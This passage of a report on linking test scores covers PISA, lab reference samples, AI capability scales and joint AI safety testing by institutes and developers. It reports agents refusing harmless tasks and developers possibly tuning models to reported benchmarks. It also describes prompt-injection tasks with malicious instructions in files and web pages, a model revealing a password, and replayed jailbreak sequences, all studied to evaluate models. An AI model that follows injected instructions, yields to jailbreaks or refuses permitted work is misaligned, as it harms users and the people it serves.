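where s₁ and s₂ are the sampling errors of the two averages and L is the linking error. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* confirms that PISA takes linking error into account in its comparisons over time.

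The latest results show this effect. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that, on average across 35 countries, scores fell by 14 points in reading, 9 in mathematics and 3 in science between 2022 and 2025. A year of schooling typically corresponds to about 20 points. The drop in science was not statistically significant, even though the 35 countries tested a very large number of students.

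A rough calculation suggests that linking error is why the drop was not significant. If sampling makes each country's average uncertain by about 3 points, the average of 35 countries is uncertain by 3/√35, or 0.5 points, and the change between two rounds by 0.7 points. A drop of 3 points is over four times that, so it would be clearly significant if sampling were the only source of error. The linking error would have to be at least about 1 point to make the drop insignificant, even allowing for rounding.

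Testing more students would not reduce this error, because it comes from the tasks. It affects all countries' changes in a similar way and doesn't affect comparisons within one round. Evaluators of AI models would face the same limit. Running a model a thousand more times on the same few anchor tasks would make its score more precise but would not improve the link much. More anchor tasks would help if their errors were independent.

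Different scoring rules can also break a link. Until 2015, PISA counted unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong, and the OECD now treats them as if they had not been part of the test. A student who gets 30 questions right and 10 wrong, and doesn't reach the last 10, would score 60% under the old rule and 75% under the new one. An AI evaluator has to make a similar decision when a model runs out of time, or refuses a task in a capability test.

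### Equating and weaker links

Equating is the strictest form of linking. Once two tests have been equated, nobody needs to know which of them a person took. Specialists usually set five conditions:

- Both tests measure the same thing.
- They measure it equally reliably.
- The conversion is symmetric, so that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score.
- No test-taker has a reason to prefer one of the tests.
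- The conversion is the same for every group of test-takers.

The need for equal reliability is the least obvious. Suppose that a regulator approves only models that fail fewer than 3% of the tasks in a safety test, and a model's true failure rate is 4%. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the model has about a 4% chance of approval. On a test of 50 similar tasks, where approval allows at most one failure, the chance is 40%. Both tests measure the same thing and are right on average, yet the developer would much prefer the short one. Converting the scores wouldn't remove that advantage, because the short test's scores would still depend more on luck.

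Two tests can be highly correlated and still measure different things. In PISA 2025, the correlation between students' science and reading scores within countries averaged 0.87, so students who are good at one tend to be good at the other. But between 2022 and 2025, the average reading score fell 14 points while the average science score hardly changed. Anyone who used science scores as a substitute for reading scores would have missed most of the decline.

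PISA also shows how a conversion can depend on the group. In 2025, girls scored 30 points higher than boys in reading and 13 points lower in mathematics. If an analyst converted mathematics scores to reading scores by lining up each group's averages, a girl's converted score would be 43 points higher than that of a boy with the same mathematics score, so a single conversion for everybody would be wrong for both groups.

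Anchor tasks have to represent the whole test for similar reasons. Li, Chen and Li (2018) point out in *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests* that multiple-choice and written-answer questions may measure different things, even when they cover the same content. If all the anchor tasks are multiple-choice, they may link the multiple-choice parts of two exams well but the written parts badly. The same problem could arise if AI developers linked tests of long agentic tasks through anchor tasks that each consist of one question and one answer.

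When two tests don't meet the conditions for equating, a weaker link may still be useful. The names vary between authors, but these are common:

| Kind of link | What the tests have in common | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | The same thing, measured equally reliably | Using converted scores interchangeably |
| Calibration | The same thing, measured with different reliability | Comparing averages of large groups, but not applying one pass mark to both tests |
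| Concordance | Similar things | Finding scores that have the same rank in a particular group |
| Prediction | Any useful correlation | Estimating one score from the other, with a margin of error |

A rule that predicts scores on one test from scores on another can't simply be reversed. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a person who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first can expect to score 1.6 above average on the second. But a person who scores 1.6 above average on the second can expect to score 1.28 above average on the first, not 2.

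If two developers have written their own tasks and definitions of harm, their safety tests will probably allow at best a concordance, which matches scores on one test to scores on the other for the models tested on both. Those matches might not hold for a new kind of model.

### Reference samples that behave like real ones

Medical laboratories check whether their methods agree by measuring the same reference sample, which often comes from a manufacturer or is pooled from many donors. Even though these laboratories have a unit, the check works only if the sample is commutable. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process* explains that a commutable material behaves like a patient's sample when different methods or laboratories test it.

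Suppose that two methods for measuring glucose agree on patients' blood. A reference sample contains 5.0 units of glucose and a preservative that makes the second method read 10% too high, so it gives 5.5. If the laboratory adjusts the second method to give 5.0 for the reference sample, a patient whose true value is 5.0 will get 5.0 from the first method but 4.5 from the second, so adjusting to the shared sample has made the two methods disagree.

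Real reference samples often fail in this way. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared five portable glucose meters with a laboratory analyser, using patients' samples and three kinds of reference material. Whole blood prepared by the researchers at three glucose levels was commutable on three, four and three of the five meters. On every meter, the results for commercial control samples and pooled serum were either inconclusive or not commutable. Whole blood, the material most like what the meters normally measure, therefore did best.

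Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that a material's commutability is always specific to a pair of measurement methods. A sample that links two laboratories well may therefore fail to link either of them to a third.

An AI model that several evaluators all test would be a kind of reference sample, and it could fail for the same reason. (This application is an inference.) Suppose that an old reference model either refuses a harmful request in a standard phrase or complies completely. Any two graders will agree about it. Newer models often give long answers that help a little, and a strict grader fails more of these than a lenient one does. Two evaluators might then get these invented failure rates:

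| Model | Evaluator A (lenient) | Evaluator B (strict) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model 1 | 5% | 8% | 0.5 |
| New model 2 | 10% | 15.5% | 0.5 |
| New model 3 | 20% | 29% | 0.5 |
| Old reference model | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The percentages for the new models differ by 3, 5.5 and 9 points, but the log-odds differ by the same amount each time, so one number would convert A's scores into B's. An analyst who relied on the old model would get the wrong number and conclude that the two evaluators use the same scale. If A gave one developer's new model a failure rate of 5% and B gave another developer's new model 8%, the second model would look more dangerous, although either evaluator would have given both models the same score.

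## Do common scales for AI capability already work?

Researchers have already used examiners' methods to put many AI models and benchmarks on common scales, mostly for capability. These scales rank models well, even those released years apart. They measure the gap between two models less reliably, and they can't remove the effects of different harnesses.

The main example comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They wanted to compare old and new models, which is difficult because benchmarks soon become too easy and evaluators move on to harder ones. They applied the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

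score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, the counterpart of a task's discrimination.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark X and a new model scores 50% on benchmark Y. (These numbers are invented, and the slope is 1 throughout.) Nobody has run either model on the other benchmark, but a third model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. Its capability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. The new model is therefore two units more capable than the old one and should score about 88% on X. The third model connects the two benchmarks much as a GNSS antenna connects a laser telescope to a radio telescope.

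Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. To fix the datum, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 from 2025 has 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The capability of the best models at any given time rose by about 0.55 units a year.

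### How well the scale fits

The fitted curves explain 86% of the variation in scores, and their predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits equally well. The curves and the line imply different distances between models that score near the top or bottom of a benchmark, so the scores alone can't show how far apart those models are.

Ho and colleagues also compared capability with a quantity that has a real unit, the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the others. The line explained 85% of the variation, and the time horizon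 doubled for every 0.19 units of capability. The same analysis on the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62% of the variation.

This is decent evidence that combining benchmarks helps, but weaker evidence that the scale measures the right thing. Both quantities have risen with successive generations of models, and any two measures of progress would agree to some extent.

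The researchers tried other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande, and the estimated capabilities hardly changed. This is reassuring about the calculation but is weak evidence about the links, since the choice affects only the datum. In a more useful test, they dropped benchmarks at random and refit the scale, repeating this 100 times. In 95% of the refits, the estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

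### Misfits that depend on the developer

Some of the misfits differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. The first is general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

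In educational testing, this would be called differential item functioning by developer, and it makes comparisons between developers depend on the choice of benchmarks. Suppose that developer A's models are 0.3 units better at coding than their average and 0.3 units worse with images, and that developer B's are the opposite. With five benchmarks of each kind, the two developers score the same. With eight coding benchmarks and two image benchmarks, A leads by 0.36 units, equivalent to about eight months of progress. These numbers are invented, but the top ten models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a much smaller imbalance could change their order.

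The researchers also looked for signs that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report results on. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, an average over all developers could hide a larger effect for one of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the method to produce a public score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is the same, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer, Bayesian fit that gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model qualifies for an ECI score if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

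Two models now fix the datum, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither score has uncertainty, and the interval for every other model describes its position relative to these two. Raw percentages can be misleading. Two of the index's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but different slopes, so as a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

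Epoch AI cautions that an ECI value means nothing by itself, and that it can shift slightly when new data arrive even if nobody has retested the model. It also acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results, so it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering ones too. This reduces the effect of selective reporting but doesn't remove it.

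Epoch AI has a partial answer to the objection that capability has more than one dimension. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. To calculate them, Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from one subject's benchmarks. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Cybersecurity was harder to add because the general index contains almost no benchmarks on it, so Epoch AI had to fit a new joint scale with 34 extra ones. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) goes further by estimating four abilities for every model. It also includes human test-takers, whom a single scale fits badly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

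Another organisation can't add private tests and expect comparable scores. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation, Anthropic built an internal version of the index from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the published ones, even though both organisations start from the same method. Two geodetic techniques with too few co-location sites have a similar problem.

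### Testing the anchors

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale to measure how fast AI prices have fallen after allowing for better models. The scale uses 4,605 scores from Epoch AI's collection, covering 782 models and 64 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues let every benchmark help link old models to new ones, whereas Zhu relies on ten anchor benchmarks. Each anchor has at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later ones, and still distinguishes the later models from one another. Zhu fitted these ten first and then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else.

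This makes the link easy to test, but any defect in an anchor affects the whole scale. Developers' own reports also supply 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

Zhu tested whether each anchor was easier or harder for models from some years than for equally capable models from others. The test could cover nine anchors, and six showed a difference. Contamination, where benchmark questions leak into training data, would explain this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. A more direct test would compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication. This is impossible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly all the models came after those benchmarks were published.

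Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the estimated fall in prices changed a great deal. The table converts Zhu's logarithmic rates for January 2025 to July 2026 into percentages:

| How Zhu treated uncertainty in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, without the six |
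|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 59% | 32% |
| Pulled uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Drew random values from each model's plausible range | 40% | 29% |

The change is small enough to be due to chance in the last row, which uses the method Zhu had chosen in advance, but not in the other two. Removing the anchors hardly affected how much the average model improved, but it roughly halved the price difference that went with a given difference in capability.

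Two scales can rank models in the same order but put different distances between them. If three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 1, 1.2 and 3 on another, the last step is 1 unit on the first scale and 1.8 on the second. A rule that required extra safety tests after any jump of more than 1.5 units would apply only on the second. Claims about the pace of progress also depend on these distances. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it uses three measures besides the ECI, so the finding doesn't depend on one scale.

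*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that modelling assumptions determine the intervals of the ECI, as they do for IQ. Neither Ho and colleagues' curves nor Zhu's anchors resolve this objection. Zhu's test shows that the choice of anchors also matters, even if everyone accepts the same formula.

Zhu's ranking also has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI over 504 models. But both rely on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so their agreement mainly tests the analysis, like a comparison of two reference frames that use the same surveys. A stricter check used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation with Zhu's scale was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

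### Overlapping benchmarks and mixed protocols

Ho and colleagues concede that because they use whole-benchmark averages, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Lin and Lin (2026) offer a remedy in *Balance of Benchmarks*. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs. They fitted a curve for each benchmark, as Ho and colleagues did, but gave less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of many others. If a benchmark appears five times under the same description, each copy gets a fifth of the weight.

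To test this, they took eight benchmarks one at a time, added four exact copies of each, refitted the scale and counted how many places each model moved in the ranking. Models moved by an average of 5.9 places when the scale was a plain average of standardised scores, 1.95 with fitted curves and equal weights, and 0.63 with the new weights. Some models still moved much further, in one case by 44 places.

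The remedy failed at first when few models had scores on the copies. When each copy had scores for a quarter of the models scored on the original, models moved an average of 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. A model scored only on the original received a fifth of the intended weight for that subject, while a model with all five scores received the full weight. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it had scores on, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

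Reweighting therefore answers the objection about duplicates, but it doesn't clearly make the ranking more accurate, because equal weights predicted the order of models on unseen benchmarks about as well. Using more benchmarks did improve accuracy. In the stricter of two comparisons, the ranking's correlation with the order on unseen benchmarks was 0.80 with a selected set of ten and 0.84 with the full collection.

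Differences in harness are a harder problem. Lin and Lin identified 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting test settings that the researchers couldn't reconcile. Leaving these out improved predictions for the same 66 unseen benchmarks, from 0.79 to 0.81 with the full collection and from 0.74 to 0.79 with the selected set. Removing data usually makes predictions worse, so the mixed settings had probably reduced accuracy to some extent, although the removal also changed the mix of subjects.

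The Rosetta Stone data have the same weakness. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but the scores from elsewhere generally come from different harnesses. When Ho and colleagues found several results for a model under different settings, they took the highest. According to Zhu's breakdown of the later collection, 23% of the scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, 34% from other organisations' leaderboards and 26% from the models' developers, while 17% have no clear source.

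As with single tasks, no fitted curve can correct for a harness that helps one developer's models equally on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about the paper, lists infrastructure for like-for-like comparison among the remaining work.

### How many shared models does a link need?

Even an organisation that revises its own test may need to convert the old scores. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the results of seven AI systems on both. It found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. This suggests that multiplying the old scores by a constant would not be enough to convert them.

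The result can also depend on how an analyst expresses the scores. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in raw percentages. The first figure suggests that the tests differ by little more than a shift, and the second suggests that they also have different units. (Costa treats this comparison as a stress test, because MMLU-Pro also demands different skills.)

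With six or seven shared systems per link, an evaluator can reliably detect errors in the slope only if they are about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% error would require roughly 23 to 31 shared systems if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems from across the whole range of scores could reduce that number, just as geodesists learn more about scale from ties that are far apart.

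A joint fit such as the ECI eases this problem, because many models and benchmarks support each link. But it helps little with a new test of dangerous capabilities that few models have taken, and it can't make up for a lack of independent sources. In Costa's record of 62 selected systems, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements come from METR's time-horizon programme, so one flaw in that programme's tasks or procedures could affect most of the measurements.

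Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question the statistical tools themselves. Psychologists developed the standard tools for human exams, but AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities may form clusters. Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation tools on benchmark results simulated under 18,000 conditions, using question properties and abilities derived from six real benchmarks. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

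This criticism applies most directly to scales that estimate the difficulty of thousands of individual questions, such as the one by Li and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimate only two numbers per benchmark, from an average of 35 models, so the size of the calculation is not a problem for them. But their models could still be clustered, and a good overall fit would not rule out the distortions that Jiang and colleagues found.

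### Publishing the answers to individual questions

Average scores hide the evidence that analysts need to find a bad anchor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore calls on evaluators to publish each question, the model's response, the score and the test conditions. The paper introduces OpenEval, a repository built to show that this is feasible. It contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

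One of their examples, from the older benchmark bAbI, is a set of puzzles meant to test deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, the groups matched the correct answers. One contained every question with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which an average score would not have shown.

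Such data would also let analysts correct a common scale more precisely. Zhu had to remove six whole benchmarks, but an analyst with the individual answers could look for the leaked questions and keep the rest as anchors.

One objection is that publishing questions makes contamination worse. The paper replies that developers could use the published questions to filter their training data, and that evaluators could hold some questions back, delay publication or give access only to verified researchers. These safeguards are sensible, but the more an evaluator restricts access, the fewer outsiders can check the results. The paper has a stronger reply to a second objection, about the extra work. Evaluators have already generated the responses, so they mainly need to convert, check and upload them.

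OpenEval's format stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, and records the model's settings. If two evaluators published results for the same model in this format, an analyst could compare the model's answers to the same question under two harnesses.

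## What happened when several evaluators tested the same models?

Government institutes have made this kind of comparison on a small scale, by giving one model the same questions and then reading each other's logs. In other arrangements, two developers have tested each other's models, and an outside company now tests many developers' models.

What an analyst can learn from each arrangement depends on which models and evaluators overlap. Suppose evaluator e tests model m, with the failure rate expressed in log-odds:

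failure score = Sₘ + Hₑ + Iₑₘ

- Sₘ is the model's own tendency to fail.
- Hₑ is the effect of the evaluator's harness and grader on all models alike.
- Iₑₘ is any further effect they have on this model in particular, for example because a prompt format suits some models better than others.

When two evaluators test one model, S cancels from the difference between their scores. That leaves the difference in H plus the difference in I, and nobody can separate the two. When one evaluator tests two models, H cancels, but any difference in I looks like a difference between the models. To detect I, at least two evaluators have to test at least two models on the same tasks. If evaluator A finds a gap of 0.5 between the models and B finds a gap of 0.2, the missing 0.3 comes from I or from chance. (Applying this formula to the exercises below is an inference.)

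### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes (AISIs) of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept for joint testing, not an attempt to learn anything new about the model. The institutes recorded their settings, and their experts met weekly.

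All three ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model makes up answers. The SQuAD2.0 score, called F1, is higher when answers contain the right words and few others.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
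| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first result was more than 6 points lower. The institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to output parsing (how the harness finds the final answer in the model's text) and token limits (which cut the text off at a certain length). Either can cause the harness to miss the answer to a problem the model solved.

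These were faults, because nobody wanted to measure whether the model could finish before an arbitrary cut-off. Correcting them cut Singapore's error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the harness had caused more than 60% of the errors first recorded. The correction lowered the log-odds of an error by about 1.0.

Singapore would have struggled to find this error alone, since 89.9% is a believable score. Like a tie discrepancy, the disagreement with the other institutes showed that something was wrong. But if all three had made the same parsing error, it would have gone unnoticed. Looking for faults only until the results agree is also risky, because nobody then looks for faults that happen to improve the agreement.

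A gap of 1.6 points remains between the US and UK scores. The ± figures match one standard error for a test of GSM8K's size (1,319 questions), so the gap is about twice its standard error if the errors are independent. Because both institutes used the same questions, the true uncertainty is probably smaller, and the gap is probably real. The UK's choice of prompt examples may explain it.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team tuned its instructions to the benchmark and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team, which gave only basic instructions. Neither score is faulty. The American score is closer to what the model can do when an evaluator works hard to help it, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Debugging should not remove this difference, just as surveyors should not average the vectors to two different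 points on a telescope. The institutes instead discussed reporting the whole range of scores across prompting strategies.

The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the results can't show which change mattered. They also can't show whether other models would gain 9.4 points from the same prompt, since a stronger model might not need the help. The institutes had only one shared model, which put them in the same position as an analyst with one co-location site.

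Joint testing doesn't always include a shared task. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, but NIST, the US standards agency, describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Differences between the tasks could explain any difference between the results.

### One harness and many graders

The institutes' network held a second exercise, on conversational tasks, in February 2025, and a third on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

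One half of it dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them and the simulated tools into eight languages besides English. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a malicious instruction in a file or on a web page. A third kind was ambiguous, such as a request to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

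Singapore ran the main tests of both agents on its own platform, and the other institutes then graded the transcripts, mainly in their own languages. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller open model, passed 23% on average, with a range of 14% to 35%.

Model A did better in every language. Within each language, the harness and the graders were the same for both models, so this is good evidence about these tasks. Comparisons between languages are weaker, because a model's poor result in Telugu could be due to the model, the translated tools or the Telugu graders. English was the only language in which several institutes checked the same grades.

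Some graders always chose between pass and fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, so a grader who marks 10 borderline passes as impossible to assess lowers it by 6 points.

Passing required competence as well as safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools on an ambiguous one. In English, execution failed in about 30% of harmless tasks. Agents also sometimes passed because they copied a malicious instruction as if it were ordinary text. So Model B's 23% doesn't mean that it acted dangerously in the other 77%, and a more capable model could score higher or lower even if it were equally inclined to cause harm.

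The highest pass rates were about 99% in the second exercise, while the best combinations of model and risk in the third reached 60–70%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agentic tasks may be harder to handle safely, but caution that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. Without a common anchor, the size of the drop has no clear meaning.

The exercise gives better evidence about graders, because two AI models, C and D, graded the same transcripts as the human graders, so any difference in the verdicts has to come from the grading. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, Model C disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and Model D about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D.

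People and AI graders sometimes disagreed about whether a request was malicious. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, people recognised the request as malicious, but the AI graders did not. They also disagreed about how much help counts as a failure. If an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask for details, people failed it for partial compliance, while some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

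The AI graders were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. This makes a simple correction impossible. Suppose that an AI grader disagrees with people on 36 of 156 tasks (23%), passing 30 that they fail and failing 6 that they pass. It then overstates the pass rate by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points would fix that language, but would make the Mandarin scores worse, since they are already too low. (The human grades are not perfect either. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes judged the same transcript differently.)

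### Changing one setting at a time

The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 professional-level puzzles, and InterCode, which has 79 that proved much easier. They first used common settings to make sure their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time, a good way to find out which parts of a harness need to be the same.

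Several settings hardly mattered. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. When the evaluators removed the Python tool, the agents usually ran Python code through the command line instead, although they used many times more tokens. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from removing either tool.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Between the lowest and highest settings, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F's other sampling settings had already excluded unlikely words. Two evaluators who agreed on a high temperature would therefore have handicapped Model E, even though they treated both models alike on paper. (UK AISI's summary attributes the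 decline to Model F, contrary to the full report.)

The results for prompts are harder to interpret. These are the average success rates on InterCode:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | Model E's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 points |
| Extra instructions on reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 points |

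Model E's lead nearly halves with one of the prompts. If that change is real, a conversion between two evaluators' scores would differ for each model. But the effect of prompts was not significant overall, so the change may be due to chance. Two models and 79 tasks are too few to tell, even with ten attempts per task.

The number of attempts matters because evaluators could score the same transcripts very differently, depending on how they count repeated attempts. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the InterCode tasks, and Model F did so for 57%. An evaluator who accepts one success in ten attempts would count all these tasks as solved, while one who averages the attempts would give partial credit.

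A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as encrypt.txt when it was actually encrypt.py, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Another task required a file from the internet that people could open in a browser but the agent's virtual machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time.

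An automated scan found problems with internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or agents may look for help online when they get stuck on tasks that are already hard. If the first explanation is right, the wording of an anchor task doesn't determine its difficulty. The same puzzle could be solvable on one evaluator's machine and impossible on another's.

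### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 next to those for its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The two companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Here two evaluators tested the same models, but each used its own tasks. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves an "enormous number of degrees of freedom", more than any one team can explore. This is a good reason to exchange tests, since each company can find problems the other hadn't thought to look for, but it also means the two sets of scores may not measure the same thing.

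o4-mini compared differently with o3 in the two companies' tests. In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, which measures whether disguised requests can get a model to help with something forbidden, o4-mini was about as robust as o3. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more often willing to help with misuse, while o3 was the most robust. Perhaps o4-mini resists disguised requests but not the kind of scenario Anthropic uses. The harnesses or graders could also account for the difference. If both companies had run the same test, an analyst could have narrowed down the explanation.

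OpenAI said that it was not aiming for exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models much better. The companies also structure system and developer messages (the instructions that come before a user's request) differently, so OpenAI left out the tests that relied on developer messages. In one of the remaining tests, Opus 4 revealed a password, but the prompt marked the start of the user's text in a format slightly different from the one Claude models use. The same attack in the usual format might not have worked.

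OpenAI mostly ran the Claude models with reasoning switched on. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it on OpenAI's scheming tests, as did the Claude models on one jailbreak test. An evaluator who wants to use Opus 4 as a shared reference model would therefore have to treat the versions with and without reasoning as two different models.

#### Prompts that attackers found on one company's models

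One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model sticks to its system instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. People had attacked particular OpenAI models and kept the sequences of messages that worked. OpenAI then replayed those messages to every model. Both Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI says it expected because the attacks targeted its own models.

This bias can be strong. Suppose that models X and Y each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, and that an attack's success against one doesn't predict its success against the other. If both are tested on 100 attacks collected because they work on X, X will fail on all of them and Y on about 10, although the two models are equally safe.

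Now suppose that X's developer uses the test to find weaknesses and fixes 95 of the 100. X fails 5% of the time and Y still fails 10%, so X looks safer. Against new attacks they might still be equal. The test can therefore favour either side, depending on how much the developer has learned from it. (This second step is an inference; OpenAI doesn't report such an effect.)

Replaying fixed messages also makes the test easier for Y. A live attacker can change tactics after each answer, but a recorded attack continues as if Y had answered like X, so it may never expose Y's own weaknesses.

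#### Why perfect scores provide no link

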